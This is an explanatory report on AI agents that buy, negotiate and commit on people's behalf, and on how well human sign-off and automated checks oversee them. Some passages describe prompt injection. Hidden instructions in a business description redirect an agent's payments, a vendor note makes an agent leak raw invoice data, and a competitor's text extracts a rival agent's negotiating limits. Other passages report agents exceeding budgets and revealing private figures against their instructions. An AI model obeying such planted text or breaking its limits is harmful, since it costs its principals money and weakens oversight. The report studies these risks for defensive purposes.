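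Companies in this field have tended to announce capabilities before their products offer them. Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026 without a launch date, price or user interface. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that coding agents might eventually buy computing power and other services within limits set by the user. Five months later, the wallet launched with a check on every purchase. OpenAI had shelved an earlier ChatGPT checkout feature that same year.

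A purchase can still fail after the user has approved it if the seller blocks agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. The broker Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are also blocking agents. Other shops' fraud filters may block agents by accident, because they were built to stop automated checkouts.

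### How much agents buy

Published volumes of agent transactions are small. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many involved an agent (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). The company has nearly 50 AI partners live on its network and expects to double that number within months. But its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in October that agent purchases would remain "very small" through 2027 compared with the rest of the business.

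In July 2026, Mastercard cited an estimate that AI agents are involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value. These figures probably overstate automated commitments, because a purchase can involve an agent and still need a human's approval. In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), Visa CEO McInerney similarly observes that people shop with AI but do not yet give it control of payments. A Mastercard survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries found 85% open to an agent's help with shopping, but far fewer willing to let one complete the purchase.

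Their caution seems reasonable for some kinds of shopping. In November, Visa (2026) published a test in which AI models had to find out what a customer needed through conversation, then either buy a suitable product or decline to buy. Visa ran 22 models from 12 developers through 15 tasks, such as choosing a television or a laptop. The models failed 42.8% of the attempts. The best models passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. A shopper can quickly reject a bad choice when an agent only drafts the purchase, but has to return the product if the agent has already bought it under a mandate. However, the test deliberately uses vague requests, and reordering the same plain boxes every month is much easier.

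Visa expects business-to-business payments, particularly automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses to catch on. Paying an invoice usually completes a commitment the company has already made, so the agent has less to decide, though it still has to notice false or duplicate invoices.

### Contracts with suppliers

Large companies have used automated negotiators for longer than shoppers have. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually. In 2021, its Canadian business tested a chatbot from Pactum on 89 suppliers of goods and services for Walmart's own use. People at the suppliers typed their replies to the chatbot, which reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, as Remko van Hoek and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. The deals saved Walmart about 1.5% on average and gave it longer to pay.

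By July 2026, Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone were all using AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The agents handle more deals than a human team could, and the terms are binding.

Binding terms do not show how much autonomy the agents have. The agents could be drafting contracts for employees to sign or closing deals themselves under a mandate. Companies rarely publish who signs these contracts or how large the contracts are.

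Companies negotiate their largest contracts individually, so the ones nobody has time to negotiate are probably small. An employee who had to sign hundreds of them a week would have little time to read any. The AI negotiators therefore probably either work under a mandate or draft agreements for a human signature that adds little. This is an inference from the number of deals, and practice may differ between the three companies.

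An agent can lose money without exceeding its mandate. PYMNTS also describes a competition, led by MIT researchers, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. One successful entrant got opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions by using prompt injection, which is text written to make another model follow hidden instructions. If the candle firm's agent revealed that it could pay up to 50 cents a box, the supplier would have little reason to offer 40, yet every order would still be within the owner's limits.

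Smaller businesses may get similar tools through payment networks. In one of Mastercard's examples, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising companies for a campaign. Agents have also closed small deals in experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which they traded employees' belongings.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed figures on how closely people supervise agents. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons they could not read the underlying data, so they had Anthropic's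 model Claude classify it and checked the results against internal data where possible.

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, but this is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. People were involved in 67% of calls on the hardest tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

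New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40%. Part of the increase may come from users learning to change the default setting, which required approval for every action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. These figures also describe an older default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several plans now default to "auto mode", which replaces the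 approval prompts with an automatic check.

The study is good evidence that people supervise coding agents less closely as they gain experience, but it provides little evidence about contracts. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A developer can restore the old version if new code fails, but the candle firm cannot try out a two-year supply contract and then undo it. Anthropic's researchers suggest that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort.

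Counting tool calls can also hide the commitments among them. Suppose an agent makes 300 calls to collect and compare quotes while the owner follows along, then accepts a quote while the owner is at lunch. The count would show human involvement in more than 99% of the calls, even though nobody approved the contract.

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible, about 8,000 in the sample, may not all be commitments either. The study's example is sending an email to a customer, which may promise nothing. The closest measure of automated commitments would be the share of calls that were irreversible and had no human involved. Multiplying the two published percentages gives about 0.2%, but that assumes people watch irreversible actions no more closely than others. They probably do watch them more closely, which would make the true share lower.

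One group of calls, in which agents trade cryptocurrency for profit, looks like automated commitment. It scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real.

### What humans still sign

For large contracts, agents mostly only help with drafting. They can search old agreements, propose clauses and compare a supplier's changes with the company's usual terms, but a manager or director normally signs. Most big companies have written rules on how much each grade of employee may commit, and the largest deals go to the board. To let an agent sign alone, a company would have to add a spending limit for it to those rules. The limit is probably low for the AI negotiators at Walmart and elsewhere.

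In hiring, software ranks applicants and may conduct a first interview, but a manager usually decides whom to employ. Rejections are easier to automate than offers because they don't commit the employer to anything, though they can harm applicants. An offer can commit the employer to years of salary.

Lending is further along than hiring. Since before language models existed, banks have automatically approved credit cards and small personal loans, using scoring software and rules that their staff set in advance. The software commits the bank under a mandate, although it typically applies a formula and does not negotiate. Large business loans still tend to go to a human loan officer or a committee. In automated trading, however, programs have for decades bought and sold securities worth enormous sums without a human approving each order.

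Treaties are at the other extreme. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's negotiator generally needs "full powers", a document naming who may represent the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. Many treaties then require ratification, often with a vote in parliament, before they bind the state. A government could have an AI agent draft an entire treaty, but under these rules a human would still have to consent to it on the state's behalf.

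## Do people get better deals from an AI adviser or from an AI that commits for them?

In the best-controlled comparison so far, groups of people did best when they could hand decisions over to an AI agent completely, although the advantage could be due to chance. Few participants wanted to play that way again. In other experiments, agents have closed large numbers of deals without supervision, but they have also exceeded their budgets and accepted the first offer they received. Nearly all of these experiments gave the agent a goal measurable in money, which makes its task much easier.

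### A trading game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) kept the AI model constant and varied only its authority. They recruited 243 people online to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player holds chips of several colours. A colour is worth a different amount to each player, and nobody can see what the chips are worth to the others. On each turn, one player makes an offer, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns. Players received $10 plus a bonus, averaging $4.50, that depended on how much value they had gained.

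Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help. The Coach waited for a player to plan a move and then commented on it. The Advisor, despite its name, drafted a complete offer or reply, which the player could submit, change or ignore. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. This gave the Delegate something like a mandate, but only for a single turn, since players chose on every turn whether to use the help or act alone.

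The researchers scored each group by its total gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible with its chips. They compared these scores with those from an earlier study, in which groups with no AI averaged 53.7% under the same rules.

| Help available | Degree of autonomy | Change in the group's score | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | Advising | +2.6 points | 15% |
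| Advisor | Drafting | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Delegate | Mandate for a single turn | +8.4 points | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. Those who chose the Advisor often said that they liked keeping control.

Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant, and only before the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Before the correction, its p-value was 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the Delegate had no effect. After the correction, the figure was 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. The standard error was four points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 16 points. These tests also compare each kind of help with no help, so they do not directly show that the Delegate beats the Advisor.

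The evidence is weaker still for individual players. Access to the Delegate raised a player's own score by 2.8 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.20. In the same games, players who never used the Delegate to make an offer scored slightly higher than those who did (21.8% of the possible gain, compared with 20.1%).

The unassisted players' score was also 21.6% above the 17.9% that players averaged in the earlier study. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the Delegate helped everyone by bringing better offers into the game. But this result isn't statistically significant either, and the researchers acknowledge that good bargainers may have been more likely to play unassisted. Such self-selection is likely part of the explanation, because in the Advisor games other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers, yet the unassisted players gained nothing.

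### Did people spoil the agent's offers?

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the Delegate's lead to a "human filter". In the Advisor games, an accepted trade that began as an AI suggestion created 3.20 units of value for the two traders together, compared with 2.68 for one that a player devised alone. But many players ignored or altered the better suggestions. They asked the Advisor for help with only 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the offers it gave them, usually to make the trade smaller. Coaching had even less effect. About 70% of players left their offer unchanged after reading the Coach's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players stuck with their first answer 96% of the time.

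The filter existed, but it may not explain most of the difference. AI-assisted offers led to 158 accepted trades in the Advisor games and 160 of almost the same quality in the Delegate games. The gap was larger for trades that players proposed by hand, with 157 in the Advisor games, worth 2.68 units each, and 186 in the Delegate games, worth 3.11. Multiplying the number of trades by their value suggests that handmade trades account for almost nine-tenths of the difference in value between the two kinds of game. A player who shrinks an AI's offer can't directly make other people's handmade offers worse. The researchers argue that cautious edits held back the whole market, while the Delegate's bolder offers lifted it. This is possible, but the experiment can't separate this effect from differences in who chose to play by hand.

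The Advisor was also at a disadvantage because players had only 60 seconds for each turn, and the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, took about ten of them to respond. Someone using the Advisor had to wait, read the suggestion and decide in the time left, while the Delegate acted on its own. The owner of the candle firm, who has a week to accept a quote for boxes, would not face that problem. Players also did not know when they were dealing with an AI, and they might have been more suspicious of its offers if they had known.

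The researchers propose a veto window for real products. It might keep most of the Delegate's advantage while giving people more of the control they wanted, but the experiment did not test it.

### Real belongings and no approval

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on Slack, haggled with each other in ordinary language, and closed deals without checking with their humans. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

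The employees had set the limits beforehand, so their agents were working under a mandate. Most employees said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The stakes were low, at about $22 a deal, and the participants were all colleagues who had volunteered.

Anthropic also ran three other markets at the same time, but their deals did not count. In two of them, each person was randomly assigned, with equal odds, either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

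The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which agent had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

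Project Deal had no market in which people approved each deal, so it cannot show whether approval would have improved the results. The fairness ratings give some reason to doubt that it would. If people could not tell from a finished deal that a better agent would have saved them $2.45, they would probably have approved it. Anthropic says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world.

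### Broken budgets and first offers

Earlier experiments had found more serious faults. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Both agents had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits, but buyer agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Seller agents agreed to prices below cost at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%.

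Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. When agents could spend 20% more than the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than the product's list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. The seller then moved its price towards that figure. Agents with more money also bargained less, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Payment software can block orders that exceed the budget, but it can't stop these overpayments because they are within the budget.

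Using a weaker agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. Weaker models bargaining against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test, paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and earned 7% to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from agents representing restaurants and contractors. With ideal search results, the best models made close to the best possible purchases. But every model strongly favoured whichever business replied first. Agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. This gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant would have gained more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

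The agents made worse purchases when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see. Some were also easy to manipulate. A business could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to itself by hiding instructions in its own description, although these attempts all failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

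Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents should assist people with high-stakes purchases rather than replace them. How much this would help depends on what the agent shows its owner. An owner who sees an order above the budget can refuse to sign it. But if the agent stopped looking after the first quote, the owner sees one reasonable order and can't tell that a better one was available. The owner could spot that mistake more easily if the agent only advised and had to present several quotes.

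### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

The best models now almost never make the simplest error in bargaining, which is accepting a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. In the main test, each model bargained with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max never accepted a deal that lost money for either side. The three oldest or weakest models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini in 36.2%. When the three leading models bargained with each other, they made three loss-making deals in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

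An AI agent that avoids losses can still get a poor price. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other two leading models, even though it was about as capable as they were by other measures. A firm could therefore pick a strong model, see no errors in its orders and still get poor deals.

Newer models also negotiate prices below a supplier's opening quote. In Fan, Shen and colleagues' *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran online shops for five simulated years, starting with 100,000 yuan each time. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 means accepting the opening quote and 1 means getting the supplier's lowest price.

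The models did worse at learning from earlier deals. For 16 of the 18 models, prices on repeat orders were higher than they would have been if the same prices had come up in random order. An agent that reorders plain boxes every month would need this skill. Models also bought from dishonest suppliers, who made up about a quarter of those available. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money, but 18.5% of its spending went to dishonest suppliers, compared with 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7. Ten of the 90 simulated years ended in bankruptcy.

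Models also still show something like the first-offer habit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller's agent several possible buyers and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Leading models tended to fix on an early high bid instead of checking whether another buyer would pay more. When the researchers trained a model by rewarding it for the profit on each deal, it learned to test the market before settling. Developers therefore seem able to train this habit away, at least when profit is the only goal.

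### Wishes that are hard to state

The chip game also had a single measure of success. Zhu, Thain and colleagues assigned every player a value for each colour, so the agent could calculate which trades would help its player. By that measure, a player who reduced an offer because a smaller one seemed fairer was making a mistake. The researchers accept that such caution might be worthwhile in a longer relationship, where trust matters, but players could not gain that benefit in a single game.

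Suppose the candle firm's agent drafts an order at 38 cents a box, and the owner switches to a supplier who charges 40. That supplier let the firm pay a month late last January, and the owner wants to keep its goodwill. On 5,000 boxes the switch costs $100, which the chip game's scoring would count as a loss caused by the human filter. The agent could have considered the goodwill only if somebody had told it, and the owner may not have thought of it until the draft arrived.

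Something similar happened in Project Deal, when an agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste remarkably well from a short interview, but it didn't know he had that board. He would almost certainly have refused the purchase if the agent had asked.

More careful instructions would help, but people differ in how well they write them. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's real aims "machine fluency". Entrants in the large MIT-led competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) could refine their instructions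 repeatedly, whereas someone buying a used car through an agent may get only one attempt.

The evidence on instructions is not entirely consistent. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Liang and Xu found that the figure in the instructions for how much each side would lose from a delay affected the division of the gains more than anything else they varied. Buyers got about 71% of the gains when the instructions made the buyer patient and the seller impatient, and about 40% when they did the opposite. The owner of the candle firm probably could not say how much a week's delay would cost the firm. Even an accurate figure might not be the best one to give the agent, because an agent that acts more patient than its principal can sometimes get a better price.

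The case for letting an agent commit is therefore strongest when a few numbers capture most of what the principal wants, as with 5,000 plain boxes for under 50 cents each by the twelfth of the month. The Delegate's higher score in the chip game is weak evidence for letting an agent commit to a family holiday or a long-term supplier. In such cases people often discover what they want by seeing a proposal and disliking something about it, and if the agent has already committed, they see the deal only after it is binding.

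## How much protection does a human signature give?

A human signature often gives less protection than it seems to. When an agent only drafts, a human still makes the last decision, but in a large experiment with a coding agent, people stopped only about one dangerous request in seven. People seem to catch more problems when errors are common, when they know the work, and when the request includes an explanation of its consequences. Requiring a signature therefore makes the most sense for large, infrequent commitments. For small routine orders, reading the draft can cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

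### A dangerous command among routine ones

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern safe commands that should be approved, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

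The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the check missed. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change over a session.

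Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to replace the prompts with the check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, so they had nothing at stake. Someone spending their own money would probably look more carefully. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than an order for slightly wrong boxes at a plausible price.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. "Severe" here means something like deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

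This check is auto mode, the default on several Claude Code plans since 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Many users had already given up on the permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

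In the same data, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people do examine larger proposals. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody planted faults in the plans and a user who rejects one may just want one step changed. Some products already rely on this kind of review, such as the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). For the candle firm, a two-year supply contract resembles a plan, while the two-hundredth order of plain boxes resembles a permission prompt.

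### Automation bias outside coding

Psychologists call the general problem automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Both conditions would be common in purchasing. An owner who rejects a drafted order has to find another supplier or send the agent back to work, and owners who buy an agent are likely to view AI favourably.

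Some of the automation bias found in experiments may come from participants who don't care about the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, or none.

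Training seems to help as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect advice 3.9% of the time, and the general public 9.0%. Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated tumour content in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an incorrect AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

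These rates are not directly comparable with the coding result. In many of the 560 assessments the AI was right, so there was no error to catch. The medical experts had also made their own estimate first. An owner who receives a finished order usually has not, but could do so with little effort by writing down the expected price and quantity before opening the draft.

Two experiments come closer to the approvals that a business or a shopper would give. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately let through about 40% of the overreach, while an automated reviewer let through about 46%.

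A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but let through about 60% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when the agent asked. Evidently, reducing the number of prompts alone doesn't make people read the remaining ones more critically.

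The contents of the approval request may matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who can't see where the file came from.

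Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each to approve or refuse, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions, they approved 32.5%. When it organised the same facts around the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), they approved 24.2%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. People also took longer to answer the consequence-based prompt (33 seconds instead of 16) and refused more of the legitimate requests (14%, up from 8%).

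Even with the ordinary prompt, these volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that unsafe requests were more common, though the experiments differ in other ways too. Half of the requests were unsafe in this experiment, as were seven of 18 actions in Yan's, but each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command among dozens of routine ones. Finding errors gives people a reason to keep looking for them, and they lose that reason when a good agent rarely makes any.

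### Paying someone to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study the same problem in terms of pay. In their "human-AI contracting paradox", a more reliable AI makes it more expensive to keep a human reviewer attentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates the model and proves a more general version of the result.

In the model, the AI makes an error with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which takes *c(e)* in time and concentration. The reviewer catches an error with probability *q(e)*, so the final result is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*). The employer can't observe effort, so it pays *R* for each correct result.

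A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *q′(e)*, where *q′(e)* is the extra chance of catching an error. The reviewer stops when this gain no longer makes up for the extra effort. Halving the AI's error rate, *p*, halves the gain, and the employer has to double *R* to restore it. The *R* needed to sustain any given level of effort is therefore proportional to 1/*p*.

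Suppose the candle firm hires someone to review its agent's orders. Let *q(e)* equal *e*, and let effort cost the reviewer *e*²/2 dollars, so that full attention to one order costs 50 cents. The firm wants half attention, which catches half of the errors and costs the reviewer 12.5 cents per order, whatever the agent's error rate. To get it, the firm must pay the reviewer $5 for every correct order if the agent gets one order in ten wrong, $50 if it gets one in a hundred wrong, and $500 if it gets one in a thousand wrong.

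More elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer, though the guaranteed growth is much slower in this general case. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the minimum pay rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so moving from one error in a hundred to one in ten thousand doubles it rather than multiplying it by a hundred.

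The result also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. In the example with one error in a hundred, a $50 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as well as paying $50 for each correct order, and the reviewer would pay the fine only once in every two hundred orders. Few employees would accept such fines, and many countries restrict them. But an owner who signs in person already bears the loss from a missed error, so the paradox is mainly a problem for companies that hire people to check an agent's work.

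Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational company might respond. It could delay adopting the better AI, drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI to keep people engaged. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a separate model that people who overrate an AI may cut their own effort so much that a better AI makes the joint result worse.

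Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The candle firm could replace one draft in twenty with a deliberately wrong order and pay the reviewer $10 for each one they catch. In the example above, that produces the same half attention for an average of 25 cents an order, however reliable the agent becomes. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. The method works only if the reviewer can't recognise a planted error without checking the order properly, and the firm must ensure that a planted order never reaches a supplier. A company with thousands of small contracts might find this worthwhile, but a twelve-person firm probably would not.

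### When does a signature pay for itself?

Asking for sign-off is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent drafts a bad commitment, *q* is the chance that the human catches it, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of one review.

The 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment can serve as an illustrative value for *q*, although it comes from coding. If one order in a hundred is bad and a review costs 50 cents (a minute of work at $30 an hour), sign-off pays when the loss from a bad order exceeds $0.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.136), or about $370. That loss may be much smaller than the price of the order. For example, a mistaken $2,000 order for plain boxes may cost the firm only the return freight if the supplier takes them back.

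Now suppose that an automated check reviews every order first. The human then adds protection only by catching a bad order that the check missed, which happened in six of 1,053 cases. That lowers *q* to 0.57% and raises the break-even loss to about $8,800. The mistaken order for 1,000 gift boxes would cost the firm up to $5,400 more than it meant to spend, which is between the two break-even losses. That loss would justify a signature if there were no other check, but not if a check as good as Anthropic's had already reviewed the order.

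| Reviewer | Bad requests caught | Sign-off pays if the loss exceeds about |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, with the consequence spelled out | 75.8% | $66 |
| Volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45% | $110 |
| Coding testers, overall | 13.6% | $370 |
| Coding testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $1,000 |
| Coding testers, behind the automated check | 0.57% | $8,800 |

The first two rows probably overstate how well sign-off works, because the volunteers expected problems in half the requests, while the calculation assumes one bad order in a hundred. The last row is very uncertain because it is based on only six cases, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $4,000 to $24,000. It also assumes that someone can build an equally good check for contracts, and the automated reviewer in Yan's experiment was much worse.

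Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. These few cases hint that people are also more likely to miss the commands that the check misses, so a human reviewer would add less protection than multiplying the two error rates suggests.

Other assumptions could strengthen or weaken the case for requiring a signature. If the agent's error rate fell to one in a thousand, every figure in the table would rise tenfold, so the sensible threshold for a signature rises as agents improve. The calculation also ignores good orders that the reviewer wrongly refuses, so it understates the cost of sign-off. However, *L* is an average over all bad commitments, and a small chance that an ordinary-looking contract contains a ruinous clause can raise it enough to justify reading every contract.

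### Responsibility, delay and deterrence

Defenders of sign-off can fairly reply that it is meant to make someone responsible as well as to catch errors. This does little for the supplier, because the firm is usually bound anyway, but the firm knows whom to ask when an order goes wrong. An executive who can go to prison for certifying false accounts also has a strong reason to read them.

Making a person responsible for a decision is less useful if they lack the means to exercise that responsibility. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person whose job is to approve a decision already made gives an automated process only the appearance of human oversight. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers approved 95% of dangerous commands, and their names would have been on those approvals as on all the others.

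A firm can also make someone responsible without asking them to approve each action. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely, but who remain responsible. Similarly, the candle firm could hold its purchasing manager responsible for a mandate, including its limits and the choice of agent, without requiring a signature on every order.

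The better argument for requiring a signature is that it slows the agent down, even if the signer reads nothing. A person who spends a minute on each order can sign at most 480 in an eight-hour day, while a faulty agent acting alone might place thousands before anyone noticed. A daily limit in the software would achieve the same thing with less effort, but only for actions that somebody had thought to limit, whereas a signature also slows down actions that nobody foresaw.

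The third reply is that review deters carelessness. An employee who expects the owner to read a contract will probably draft it more carefully, and a dishonest supplier may not bother to hide instructions for the agent if a human will see the order. It is less clear whether an AI agent drafts more carefully when it expects a review. Even a small deterrent effect could prevent more bad orders than review catches. If it cut the share of bad orders from 1.2% to 1%, it would prevent more of them than reviewers would catch among the rest at the testers' 13.6% detection rate. Anthropic's experiment could not measure deterrence because the company planted the dangerous commands itself.

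### What a reviewer needs

These replies are easier to accept if the reviewer can judge the agent's work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) set out four conditions for that. Reviewers need adequate knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that developers concentrate on intervention because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than explaining clearly what an agent has done.

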